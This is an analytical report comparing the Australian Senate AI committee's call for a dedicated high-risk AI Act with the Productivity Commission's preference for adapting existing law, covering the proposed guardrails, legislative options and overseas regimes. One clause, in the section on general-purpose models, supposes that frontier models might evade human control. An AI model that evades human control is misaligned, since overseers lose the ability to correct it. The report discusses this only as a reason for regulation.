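# Does Australia need a dedicated AI law? The Senate's AI committee and the Productivity Commission compared

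## The two bodies and the proposal they judged

Australia has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Companies that build or use AI there must follow laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes, covering privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, copyright, workplace relations, and specific sectors such as medical devices and airline safety. In 2023 the federal government began asking whether those laws were enough, and two official bodies have since given it opposite advice. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. In December 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended relying on existing law and writing AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Both bodies considered a September 2024 government proposal that would have imposed ten duties, called mandatory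 guardrails, on the developers and users of high-risk AI.

### A Senate inquiry and an economic adviser

The Senate created its AI committee on 26 March 2024 as a select committee, a temporary group of senators set up to look into one subject. Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired it, and its members came from the governing Labor Party, the opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independents.

According to *Introduction and background* (2024), the opening chapter of the final report by the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, the Senate gave the committee seven terms of reference. Four concern harm or ways of containing it: bias, discrimination and error; other countries' approaches to AI risk; threats to democracy; and the environmental impact of AI. Two concern opportunities, and one concerns trends. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings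 between May and September 2024. The Senate then extended the deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that the inquiry could consider the US presidential election and the possible effect on it of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). The senators concluded that the effect was small.

The Commission is a permanent body, independent under an Act of Parliament. Its inquiry began with a request from the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, which it received on 13 December 2024, seventeen days after the committee's deadline. In the request, reprinted in the Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), Chalmers asked for five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of the government's productivity agenda, and for reforms with measurable benefits where possible. The request does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The Commission examined AI under the pillar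 on data and digital technology, alongside privacy law and the format of company accounts.

These briefs led the two bodies towards different questions. The Senate asked its committee what AI might do to Australians and how other governments were handling it, which leads naturally to asking whether Australian law stops the harm in time. The Treasurer asked the Commission what would make the economy more productive. From that starting point, a new rule about AI is first of all a cost, justified only if it deals with a risk that no existing rule covers. The committee's terms also included economic growth, and the Commission accepted that AI has downside risks, but some of the difference between the two bodies existed before either had heard any evidence.

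Neither the committee nor the Commission can make law, and their recommendations bind nobody, including the Senate. The committee's recommendations are those of its majority. The Commission had the advantage that the government had asked for its advice.

### The January 2024 finding

The government had argued before the committee did that existing law falls short. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), published on 17 January 2024 after a public consultation the previous winter, found that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and that more work was needed on the response to harms afterwards.

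Early in the document, the government wrote that existing laws "likely" do not prevent these harms, but its later list of conclusions omits the word "likely". The committee reproduced the firmer version in its chapter on regulation, the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, and that version has remained in use.

The finding rested mostly on what people had told the government in about 510 submissions and a round of meetings, not on a statute-by-statute check. The government funded reviews of health, consumer and copyright law for AI problems only in the next Budget, some months later. So in January 2024 it had good reason to think there was a gap but had not yet measured it. That order matters for the Commission's case, which is largely that the government must measure the gap first.

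The finding depends on the difference between preventive and remedial rules (*ex ante* and *ex post* in legal terms). An employer might use an AI tool to rank job applicants, and the tool might have learned from past hiring decisions to mark women down, as a recruiting program at Amazon did before the company dropped it. Discrimination law already provides a remedy, because a woman who misses out can complain afterwards. But she has to know that software ranked her, suspect that it ranked her unfairly, and find some way to prove it. The interim response gave almost the same example, noting that people whom a "black box" system turns down may be unable to understand or question the decision. A preventive rule would require somebody to test the tool on men and women before it ranked any applicants.

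The government argued that AI needs more prevention than other software mainly because of its speed and scale. A biased product can harm applicants at every firm that buys it, not just those a single biased manager would assess, and some of that harm is hard to reverse. The government also pointed to catastrophic misuse and to harms that fall on whole groups, where no single person has much of a claim.

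Preventive rules need not be specific to AI. Australia's regime for medicines and medical devices makes companies show that a product is safe before they sell it, whether or not it contains AI. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harms, has used a general online safety law to make search engines and some generative AI services guard against the worst illegal material. The January finding therefore supports more prevention, but it leaves open whether that should come from one AI statute or from amendments to twenty older ones. The government said at the time that it was open to either. In their submissions, industry groups had preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. The committee and the Commission later divided in much the same way.

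### What counted as high-risk, and what the guardrails required

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the detailed proposal eight months later, in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). By then the committee had held five of its six hearings, so most of its witnesses had spoken before they could have read the proposal. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reported that consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October and that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

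The department wanted to leave low-risk AI largely alone, so nearly everything hangs on the definition of high risk. It proposed two routes in.

One is based on how people will use a system. An organisation would weigh the possible harm to a person's rights, physical or mental health, safety and legal position; the harm to groups and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law; and how severe and widespread all of this might be. In the department's view, a tool that scans CVs and decides who is suitable would be high-risk because it affects access to work and may discriminate. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be. The alternative was a fixed list of high-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act. A list gives firms more certainty but can include harmless uses. Principles like these avoid that problem, but they leave each firm to judge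 its own product, and a firm has an obvious interest in deciding that its product is not high-risk.

The other route does not depend on how people use a model. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because nobody can foresee every application. It also asked whether a narrower test would do, such as a threshold of computing power or the advice of a scientific panel. The draft definition is very broad, covering any model that people can use or adapt "for a variety of purposes". Most of the highly capable models come from overseas, so a large part of this duty would have fallen on foreign companies.

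The ten guardrails themselves fall into four rough groups:

- **Governance.** An organisation publishes who is accountable for the system (guardrail 1) and runs a process for finding and reducing its risks (2).
- **Data and testing.** It checks the quality, origin and legality of its data and secures the system (3), then tests the system before release and keeps monitoring it (4).
- **People.** It makes sure that a human can understand the system and step in (5), tells people when AI is making decisions about them or talking to them (6), and gives them a way to challenge the result (7).
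- **Proof.** It shares information with other firms in the supply chain (8), keeps records that outsiders can inspect (9), and completes a conformity assessment, meaning a check that the system meets the guardrails, before the system goes on the market (10).

The department split these duties between developers, who build or adapt a system, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. With the hiring tool, the software vendor would test for bias, document the training data, explain the tool's limits to its customers and complete the assessment. The employer would train its recruiters to read the rankings sceptically, tell applicants about the tool, handle their complaints and report faults to the vendor. The split is meant to give each duty to whoever can act on the problem, since an employer usually can't retrain a model it has rented.

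The department did not settle two questions that affect the cost. It did not decide whether the developer, an outside auditor or a government body would carry out conformity assessments. An outside audit is more rigorous than self-assessment but costs more, and a business reading the paper could not tell which it would face. The department also conceded that record-keeping can be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized firms, and asked for ideas on how to reduce it.

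### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The guardrails were the same under every option. The options differed in which laws would contain the guardrails and who would enforce them, and the hiring tool example shows how much these differences matter.

**Option 1** was to amend existing laws one at a time. The agencies responsible for workplace, discrimination and privacy law would each review their own Acts and add any missing guardrails. Our employer might have to inform applicants under one Act and keep records under another, with a different regulator for each. The vendor might escape most of these duties, because many existing laws bind the firm that uses a system and not the firm that built it. The software might not have to be tested before sale either. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accepted that this option allows pre-market duties only where a sector's law already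 provides for them, and hiring software has no equivalent of the medicines regulator. The option's advantages are that businesses and regulators already know these laws, firms that work in a single sector avoid duplicate rules, and government can learn as it goes.

**Option 2** was a framework law. Parliament would define high risk and the guardrails once, but the provisions would have no effect until other Acts were amended to apply them. The hiring tool would count as high-risk from the first day, but no duty would apply until, say, workplace law referred to the framework. The existing regulator would then enforce that duty with its existing penalties. This would avoid ten agencies writing ten definitions, but it would not extend any regulator's powers, so the regulator may still be unable to act against the vendor.

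**Option 3**, the whole-of-economy law, was a single AI Act with standalone duties. The vendor would have to test and assess the tool before selling it, and the employer would have its own duties from the day it started using the tool. An AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, could enforce the Act against both. Where a sector's law already met the standard, as with software in medical devices, that law would take precedence. The drawbacks are the risk of overlapping obligations, the need for more coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to set up or expand a regulator.

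The department officially had no favourite, but its analysis leans towards option 3. It wrote that option 1 was likely to make existing gaps worse, but that good drafting could avoid two of the three drawbacks it listed for option 3. That expects a lot of drafting. The model for those carve-outs was a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law, so nobody has seen how they work in practice.

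All three options include the guardrails and differ only in the legal form they would take. The committee accepted that the guardrails should exist and chose a legal form for them. The Commission rejected that premise, at least until someone shows, for each use of AI, that existing law is inadequate. Both bodies agreed that rules should be proportionate to risk, and the department had cited an earlier Commission inquiry in support of that approach.

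### From the finding to November 2026

- **17 January 2024:** the government finds that existing law does not adequately prevent AI harms.
- **26 March 2024:** the Senate sets up the committee.
- **5 September 2024:** the government opens consultation on the mandatory guardrails.
- **26 November 2024:** the committee recommends option 3.
- **13 December 2024:** the Commission receives the Treasurer's request.
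- **August 2025:** the Commission publishes its interim report.
- **Early December 2025:** the government commits itself to building on existing laws in its National AI Plan.
- **10 December 2025:** the Commission delivers its final report, with AI-specific regulation as a last resort.
- **April 2026:** the government keeps established laws as the foundation in its reply to the committee, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026).
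- **10 November 2026:** the government announces mandatory safeguards, and a regulator to enforce them, for the companies that build the most advanced AI.
- **November 2026:** a later and separate parliamentary inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, reports.

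## The Senate committee's case for one AI law

The committee made 13 recommendations in November 2024, and four of them set out the AI law it wanted. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) lists them:

- Recommendation 1: the government should bring in "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI", and should follow option 3 of the September 2024 proposals paper.
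- Recommendation 2: that law should define high-risk uses by principles, together with "a non-exhaustive list of explicitly defined high-risk AI uses".
- Recommendation 3: the list should explicitly include general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.
- Recommendation 5: whichever way the government defines high risk, the definition must clearly cover "AI that impacts on the rights of people at work".

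### The argument for a single Act

The committee gave its reasons at the end of the Parliament of Australia chapter on regulation. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. High-risk AI threatens broad, large-scale harm, and the government has already conceded that current law is not enough.
2. If Parliament only adapts existing frameworks, the rules will be siloed and inconsistent, and the gaps between them will get worse.
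3. Governments reform some areas before others, so rights in the areas that wait may "fall through the cracks".
4. AI changes quickly, so Parliament would have to keep updating many separate statutes.
5. A single Act avoids these problems, and Parliament could still amend a particular law where an area needs it.

The committee's examples of harm include biased decisions made in large numbers, invented facts in medical or legal work, and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) that could help someone design a chemical weapon. A government could reasonably deal with each of these under a different law, so the range of harms does not by itself call for one broad law.

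The department's proposals paper, which the committee summarised and mostly adopted by reference, gives a better reason for a single Act. Many existing laws assume that a human acts and decides. A woman rejected by hiring software and a borrower rejected by lending software would rely on different statutes, but neither can see how the software reached its answer. If twenty Acts share the same faulty assumption, there is a good case for correcting it in a single law.

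The committee was less fair to opponents of a dedicated law. It wrote that the arguments for adapting existing law came "particularly from the big tech companies", but its chapter also cites the public broadcaster SBS, the Financial Services Council and the Governance Institute of Australia making versions of that argument. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, made a similar case. She told the senators that discrimination law already covers advances in technology and that specific rules should deal with any gaps AI has opened. The Human Rights Law Centre, by contrast, wanted an Act on the European model, mainly because European law makes developers document their systems and disclose how they work.

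The committee's other recommendations weaken the point about constant updating. The committee also recommended extending work health and safety law to AI, changing privacy law, and creating a legal framework for automated decisions in government services. Parliament would have to keep all of those current as well as the new Act.

The committee conceded that an Act might duplicate existing rules, and said that the government should try to minimise this. It accepted the risk because it expected an Act to bring economy-wide coordination and coverage, regulatory efficiency, and consistency with other countries. It did not estimate the burden of duplication or the size of the benefits. It is also not obvious that an Act would make regulation more efficient, since a firm that had to comply with both an AI Act and the Privacy Act might find the arrangement inefficient.

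The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry had raised this worry about Europe, where the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, both govern AI that handles personal data. The complaint has since come up in Colorado. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups had asked the state's attorney general to revisit draft AI rules, partly because the rules might conflict with existing law. These groups have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but banks do answer to other regulators.

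### Principles with an open list

Recommendation 2 is a compromise between the two methods in the proposals paper. The committee thought that a list alone would be too prescriptive and might omit unforeseen dangerous uses, while principles alone would give firms too little certainty. With an open list, the principles cover unforeseen uses and the examples give firms some certainty. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia, which often want different things from regulation, both supported this approach.

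McGrath and Reynolds, in their *Dissenting report*, replied for the Coalition that a list is redundant if the principles are robust enough, because the principles will already cover everything on it. That is right about coverage, but a list also makes it easier to tell what is covered. The vendor of a hiring tool would much rather read "recruitment software" in the Act than pay a lawyer to weigh up the severity and likelihood of harm.

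The two senators opposed recommendation 5 outright, arguing that not every use of AI by people at work is high-risk. This slightly misreads the recommendation. The committee asked for the law to cover AI that affects workers' rights, so an employee who drafts an email with a chatbot would presumably fall outside it. But "impacts on the rights" is loose wording and could easily lead to years of argument over rostering software.

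### Is a general-purpose model a "use"?

Recommendation 3 came largely out of the committee's own dealings with Amazon, Meta and Google, which it had asked about their training data.

Amazon confirmed that it had used a "limited number" of voice recordings from Alexa devices in people's homes, but would not say whether it trained on content from Prime Video, Kindle or Audible. The senators asked Google which of 28 of its products and services had supplied user data. Google answered that it trains only on publicly available data, and referred them to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts dating back to 2007. It did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp, or about photos parents had posted of their children.

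The committee also cited Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores models on 100 indicators of openness. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

Besides this opacity, the committee cited the companies' market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material without consent, and the wide range of uses for the models. Some of the companies had objected that compliance would be burdensome, but the committee replied that a firm with the resources to build such a model has the resources to comply.

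Most of this is a case against how three companies behave, not evidence that their models are dangerous. Their silence about what they train on is a copyright problem for Kindle books and a privacy problem for Alexa recordings. A simple duty to disclose training data would deal with both, and the committee proposed one for copyrighted works in recommendation 9. The chapter's more relevant reason is that frontier models might help people make weapons or might evade human control, but that supports regulating the most capable models, not every general-purpose one. The point about resources is also too broad. It holds for Google, but not for a small Australian firm that adapts someone else's model, and the department counted such firms as developers too.

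A year later, the Productivity Commission objected to the government's version of the idea, warning that classing all such models above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk could capture common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

This does not fully answer the senators, who meant to cover ChatGPT and proposed no threshold. The Commission also has to show that the cost of putting these duties on a tool people mostly use for ordinary tasks would outweigh the harm prevented.

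Whether that premise holds depends on who would have the duties. If only the developer has them, OpenAI must test and document its model, and a café owner who uses ChatGPT to write a menu has nothing to do. If the high-risk label also applies to everyone who deploys the model, the café owner is running a high-risk system, and the government's promise to leave low-risk AI alone would have little effect. The committee's reasoning mentions only higher requirements for "these developers", which suggests that only developers would have duties. But the guardrails also put duties on deployers, and recommendation 3 does not exempt them.

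A model is not a use in any ordinary sense, since the same model can write a menu and rank job applicants. Applying the department's principles means judging how severe and widespread the harm from a use might be, which nobody can do before knowing the use. The proposals paper dealt with this by bringing general-purpose models under the guardrails separately, whereas the committee put them on the list of uses. The paper's own terms were also unclear. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* asked for clarity on the definition and quoted a passage that explains these models as "AI systems that could be used for a wide range of purposes", although a model is only a component of a system, which is the product people use.

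The committee's wording can work if "use" means "supply", because the law can regulate a company's release of a model for any purpose. But the strictness of the rules would then have to depend on what the model can do, since its uses are still unknown.

European lawmakers took that route. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the EU regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter for the models during negotiations. The committee therefore recommended a classification that Europe does not use, although it wanted Australian law to match Europe's. A separate chapter on models would have solved the problem and met much of the Commission's objection. It would also have shown that rules for model developers do not depend on a general Act for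 high-risk uses.

### Would an Act have matched other countries' laws?

The committee expected an Act to fit the approaches, or intended approaches, of "the EU, Canada, the UK and the US (including Colorado)". Both bodies thought consistency with other countries mattered. The Productivity Commission wrote that Australia has good reasons to be a "regulation taker", because it imports much of its AI and most of its producers want to sell abroad. On this point the two bodies disagree mainly about the facts.

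The Commission checked the 38 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in December 2025. It weighted them by the size of their economies and split the United States by state:

| AI-specific law | Share of OECD GDP | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None passed | 49% | Australia, Canada, the UK, most US states |
| Passed, but narrow | 16% | Japan, California, Texas, Utah |
| Passed and broad | 35% | EU members, South Korea, Colorado |

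These figures do not support the idea that an Act would have put Australia in the mainstream, but they depend on the method of counting. Broad laws cover 23 of the 38 countries, a clear majority, but those laws represent only two separate political decisions, because 22 of the 23 countries share one EU statute. The 49 per cent also includes countries worth 21 per cent of OECD GDP where a bill had been introduced, although some of those bills, like Canada's, were already dead.

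The committee's claim was already shaky when the committee made it. Its own chapter describes a British policy of working through existing regulators and an American executive order that relied on guidelines rather than European-style enforcement. Britain's new government had announced an AI bill in July 2024, but by December 2025 the only bill the Commission could cite was a private member's bill that had not reached its second reading.

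Several of these places have changed course since. In the EU, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act in June 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament briefing, was that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard only in October 2026. The legal scholar Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), called the changes more cosmetic than real because they delay the rules without fixing what she regards as overregulation. The EU still has its Act, which is what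 matters for the committee's case, but a government thinking of copying it would notice that the high-risk rules have yet to start.

Canada has moved away from a general AI law and is now writing separate laws for separate problems, one of them specific to AI. Its June 2026 strategy centred on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI (Ha, 2026, *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). Days later the government introduced Bill C-34, which would place a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). A privacy bill arrived in the same weeks (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

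Colorado, the one American state the committee named, repealed its AI law before it took effect. The replacement covers technology that processes personal data and contributes to consequential decisions about people, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, by the law firm Constangy, describes the change as replacing broad governance duties with requirements for notice, recordkeeping and human review.

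The new Colorado law generally applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and still covers hiring. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that employers must give notice of the tool and, if they reject an applicant, describe in plain language what part the tool played. Colorado has kept rules similar to the Australian guardrails on informing people, letting them challenge results and keeping records, but has dropped the broader risk-management programme. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes. That seems fair, but the new law is much narrower than the Act the committee had in mind.

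South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024, a month after the committee reported, and the law took effect in January 2026. The senators had not included South Korea among the countries they hoped to match.

Of the four jurisdictions on the committee's list, only the EU still has a broad AI Act. An Australian Act could suit firms that sell to Europe and must meet European rules anyway, but that is a smaller benefit than the committee claimed.

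### Disagreement within the committee

McGrath and Reynolds wrote that they "do not necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but that whole-of-economy guardrails should be "a last resort", for gaps that Parliament cannot close by amending existing law. Their reason was that an Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" when productivity growth was already close to zero.

The Commission used the same phrase in its final report a year later, adding a condition about technology-neutral law. The idea therefore had political support before the government's economic adviser adopted it, which makes it harder to present the dispute as one between senators and economists.

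McGrath and Reynolds also attacked the government for doing "absolutely nothing" in the ten months since it found existing law inadequate. That criticism is hard to reconcile with their view that an Act should be a last resort, unless they wanted quick amendments to existing laws, and they proposed few of those. They were as annoyed as everyone else by the technology companies' answers.

Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, took the opposite view on timing. The independent senator supported all of the majority's recommendations but thought some should "go further, faster". He wanted the government to prioritise a guardrails bill in the next sitting period because he worried that the parliamentary term might otherwise end first. Consultation on the proposals paper had closed only weeks earlier, so the drafters would have had to work very quickly. He also asked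 the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget.

### The government's reply

The government took sixteen months to reply. Its response, tabled on 1 April 2026, is arranged by theme and does not accept or reject the recommendations one by one (Australian Government, 2026). Recommendations 1, 2, 3 and 5 are grouped with several others in a part on safety and regulation. The only indication of whether the government accepts option 3 is one sentence that commits it to "ensuring that established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, which implies that it does not, at least for now.

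The government listed changes to particular laws in place of an Act. It had amended the Criminal Code in 2024 to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers AI-generated images. It had also promised a digital duty of care for online services and reviewed the rules for health care and medical devices. This looks much like option 1, which the committee had rejected, except that the government did not commit to putting the ten guardrails into each law.

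The nearest thing to a new protection for the job applicant is a change to the Privacy Act that takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations under the Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use. But the committee cited research that found an Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter, so an applicant may well never see this information. The change also does not require anyone to test the hiring tool for bias before selling it.

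On work more broadly, the government offered reviews of employment law and continuing talks with employers and unions. Recommendation 5 had no definition of high risk to amend, because there was no Act.

Pocock came closer to getting what he wanted on the safety centre. The government gave $29.8 million over four years to an Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models and advises ministers and regulators, but said the institute "will not be a regulator". The government also wrote that it was considering where further action would be needed as new frontier capabilities emerged. Seven months later it announced the November 2026 safeguards for frontier AI companies.

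## The Productivity Commission's case for using existing law first

The Productivity Commission published the core of its argument before the Senate committee existed, in *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, a set of three research papers released on 1 February 2024. The second paper deals with regulation. Its main claim is that many harms from AI are "old wine in new bottles", which existing law already handles. One example comes from a European worry that AI could produce inaudible sounds that keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits truck drivers' hours, so driving too long is illegal whatever device encourages it. The example is convenient because excess hours are much easier to detect than bias in a ranking of job applicants.

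The Productivity Commission put the same view to the committee in May 2024. One of the three main points in its submission, *Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), was that regulation should enable people to adopt AI, "not stifle it". The Commission was blunter that October in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its response to the government's proposals paper, where it said its framework "rules out option 3", the whole-of-economy law. It reasoned that a court's reading of an AI Act in a competition case, for example, would be unlikely to carry over neatly to health care or company law, and that an Act clear enough to avoid this would be very hard to draft.

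The October 2024 submission did not reject the guardrails. The Productivity Commission preferred options 1 and 2, both of which would have put the guardrails into law, so its main objection to option 3 was to its legal form. In its August 2025 interim report, the Commission went further and recommended that the government pause all steps to mandate the guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing law for gaps. In the Commission's announcement of 5 August, Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could make Australia "fall behind the curve".

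### Recommendations 1.1 and 1.2

The final report of December 2025 has no recommendation to pause, presumably because the government had dropped the proposal by then. The Productivity Commission made two recommendations on AI regulation:

- **Recommendation 1.1** is that the government should complete, publish and act on its current reviews of legal gaps "as soon as possible", and immediately start any that are missing. Each review should consider how people use AI, the additional risk of harm in a specific use compared with the status quo, and whether existing frameworks cover that risk, potentially with better guidance and enforcement. If they do not, the review should work out how to modify them. Any regulatory response should be proportionate, based on risk and outcomes, and technology-neutral where possible.
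- **Recommendation 1.2** is that governments should consider AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, and only for uses that meet two conditions: existing frameworks "cannot be sufficiently adapted to handle AI-related harms", and technology-neutral rules "are not feasible or cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". The recommendation expressly covers whole-of-economy regulation, including the EU's AI Act and the mandatory guardrails.

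The last part of the second condition is new and fixes a problem in the draft recommendation. The draft allowed AI-specific rules only if technology-neutral rules were not feasible, so a technology-neutral law that was feasible but weak would have been enough to block AI-specific ones.

The Commission therefore allows for AI-specific rules, and in theory even an economy-wide law could pass its test. But the test applies to each use of AI separately, so a general Act would be justified only if a great many uses shared the same gap and changes to existing law couldn't fix it.

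### Applying the test to a hiring tool

Recommendations 1.1 and 1.2, read with the 2024 research paper, give a government agency six steps. For software that ranks job applicants, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Identify the use.** The agency looks at what employers do with the software now or will probably do soon, and ignores more speculative uses.
2. **Measure the added risk.** The comparison is with hiring without AI, where managers also discriminate. A biased tool could still reduce discrimination if the managers it replaces were worse. The agency also works out who can control the risk, which here means the vendor for the training data and the employer for how recruiters use the rankings.
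3. **Check existing law.** Discrimination law already forbids the outcome. Clearer guidance from the regulator, or more money for enforcement, might be enough.
4. **Amend that law.** If it isn't enough, Parliament could, for example, make employers explain a rejection to the applicant.
5. **Try a technology-neutral law.** Parliament could require anyone who sells a selection test to employers to check it for bias, whether the test is an AI model or a paper questionnaire.
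6. **Write AI-specific rules.** The agency reaches this step only if the earlier ones fail, and the rules must still do more good than harm. In its 2024 paper the Productivity Commission also wanted a review after about five years, to renew or remove such rules before they became obsolete. Neither of the 2025 recommendations includes that safeguard.

The second step is sensible in principle but hard to apply. An agency would need to know how biased human recruiters are, and few employers collect that information, let alone publish it. The choice of benchmark can also decide the answer. The Commission's own example compares a self-driving car with a "safe, licensed, human driver", which is a higher standard than its principle seems to require, because actual drivers include tired and drunk ones.

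The Gradient Institute (2025) objected to the whole method in its response to the interim report. It accepted that the approach can work for traditional technologies and some forms of AI, but argued that advanced AI is different because it is general-purpose and its capabilities develop unpredictably. This is a problem for the first step, because an agency can study how employers use hiring software but not a use that nobody has thought of yet. The Commission had said in 2024 that effective regulation "requires patience, to wait to see what uses actually develop". Waiting is reasonable for harms that can later be reversed or compensated, but much riskier for harms that can't be undone.

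### Four kinds of gap

The Productivity Commission's final report describes four ways AI can create a gap in the law and gives a preferred remedy for each.

| Kind of gap | Example | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common | Sexual deepfakes | New technology-neutral law |
| A law covers the harm but may not apply to AI | Unclear meaning of "manufacturer" | Clearer wording |
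| A law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Fraud | Stronger enforcement or penalties |
| A law applies, but AI makes liability hard to establish | Decisions by opaque systems | Varies with the law |

The Commission's main example is deepfakes. Faking a convincing sexual image used to be difficult and expensive, and AI made it cheap. The offence of sharing sexual images without consent, which Parliament amended in 2024, covers both real and fake images, however they were made, so it will still apply when the software changes. But it punishes the person who shares an image, usually after the harm has begun, and puts no duty on the company whose product made the image. The government complained in January 2024 that existing law did too little to prevent harm, and this offence prevents it only by deterrence.

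The meaning of "manufacturer" is an easier problem to solve. One company might train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell the finished product, and it is not obvious which of them the law should treat as the manufacturer. A Treasury review found that the Australian Consumer Law might need a new definition to settle this. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, found a similar problem with both "manufacturer" and "sponsor" in its own Act. Parliament can fix each Act with a short amendment, as the Commission would prefer, but having to fix the same word in two Acts is a small example of the problem the committee complained about.

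The rejected job applicant, who would struggle to prove her claim, has the fourth kind of problem. The Commission acknowledged that "black box" systems might make causation harder to establish, and that courts might have to consider whether a model can be somebody's legal "agent". It said that a full treatment of liability was beyond its inquiry. That is reasonable in a report that also covers company accounts, but it leaves the Commission's case least developed on the issue that most supports a new law.

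### Technology neutrality and the rules for cars

The Commission gave several reasons for aiming laws at harms rather than tools. Such laws stay relevant as technology changes. They do not discourage a firm from adopting a new tool when the old one is just as risky. They also leave fewer loopholes. If the law only banned employers from discriminating through reckless use of AI, an employer who discriminated using a spreadsheet would not be covered.

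Robodebt, the Australian government scheme that sent welfare recipients automated and often wrong debt notices, is a good argument for using existing law first, although the example comes from critics of the Commission. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, cited it as a warning about automated decisions without proper controls. They acknowledged that it relied on a fairly crude algorithm and was not an AI system. A law that covered only AI could easily have missed it.

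The Commission also named cars as an exception. A model must meet the Australian Design Rules, which set safety requirements for vehicles, before anyone can import it. The Commission explained that the government had judged technology-neutral law insufficient to deal with vehicle defects and malfunctions. The Commission therefore accepts that some products need their own rules, and that makers should sometimes have to meet them before sale.

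This is close to what the guardrails would have required of AI developers. The comparison with cars holds for hiring software, which has one use and a well-known danger, although the Commission could reply that a general-purpose model has neither a known use nor known dangers. The 2024 paper even praised road law for dividing duties between manufacturers and drivers, with some applying before an accident and some after, and predicted that efficient AI regulation would take a similar form.

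### Do the guardrails duplicate existing law?

Apart from its worry about general-purpose models, the Commission had two main objections to making the guardrails compulsory. One was that they did not account for what existing law, or a new technology-neutral law, could do about the same risks. The guardrails would have applied to every high-risk use, including uses that other rules already controlled, so some firms would have had to comply with two sets of rules to achieve the same result.

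The Productivity Commission's best evidence came from medical devices. Its interim report cited the Therapeutic Goods Administration's finding that all ten proposed guardrails had close parallels in the agency's existing rules. A company legally selling an AI-based device would probably already meet the aims of the guardrails, but under the proposal it would have to prove this again.

The Commission's medical device example is weaker than it looks, because even option 3 would have let the medical device rules take precedence. The Commission showed that duplication was possible in a sector with an unusually thorough regulator. Hiring software has no such regulator, so there is much less to duplicate.

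### Processes and outcomes

The Commission's other objection was that the guardrails regulate processes such as testing and record-keeping, and so "do not directly prevent harm". A vendor could write a risk plan, keep good records and still sell a biased tool. Even so, the Commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance, especially for small businesses, and noted that many large companies already did something similar.

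But all ten guardrails have close parallels in the medicines rules, which the Commission held up as adequate, so those rules must contain much the same processes. The Commission therefore can't consistently object to process rules as such. Its objection must be to adding them where they bring no benefit, and whether they bring any again depends on the sector.

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) argued that they would bring a benefit almost everywhere. The Productivity Commission quoted the centre as saying that complex and opaque AI systems and supply chains make "application of any existing laws extremely difficult". The centre wanted an overarching statute so that the existing laws could work. On this view, a record-keeping duty prevents nothing directly but is still useful, because a rejected applicant could use the records to prove discrimination.

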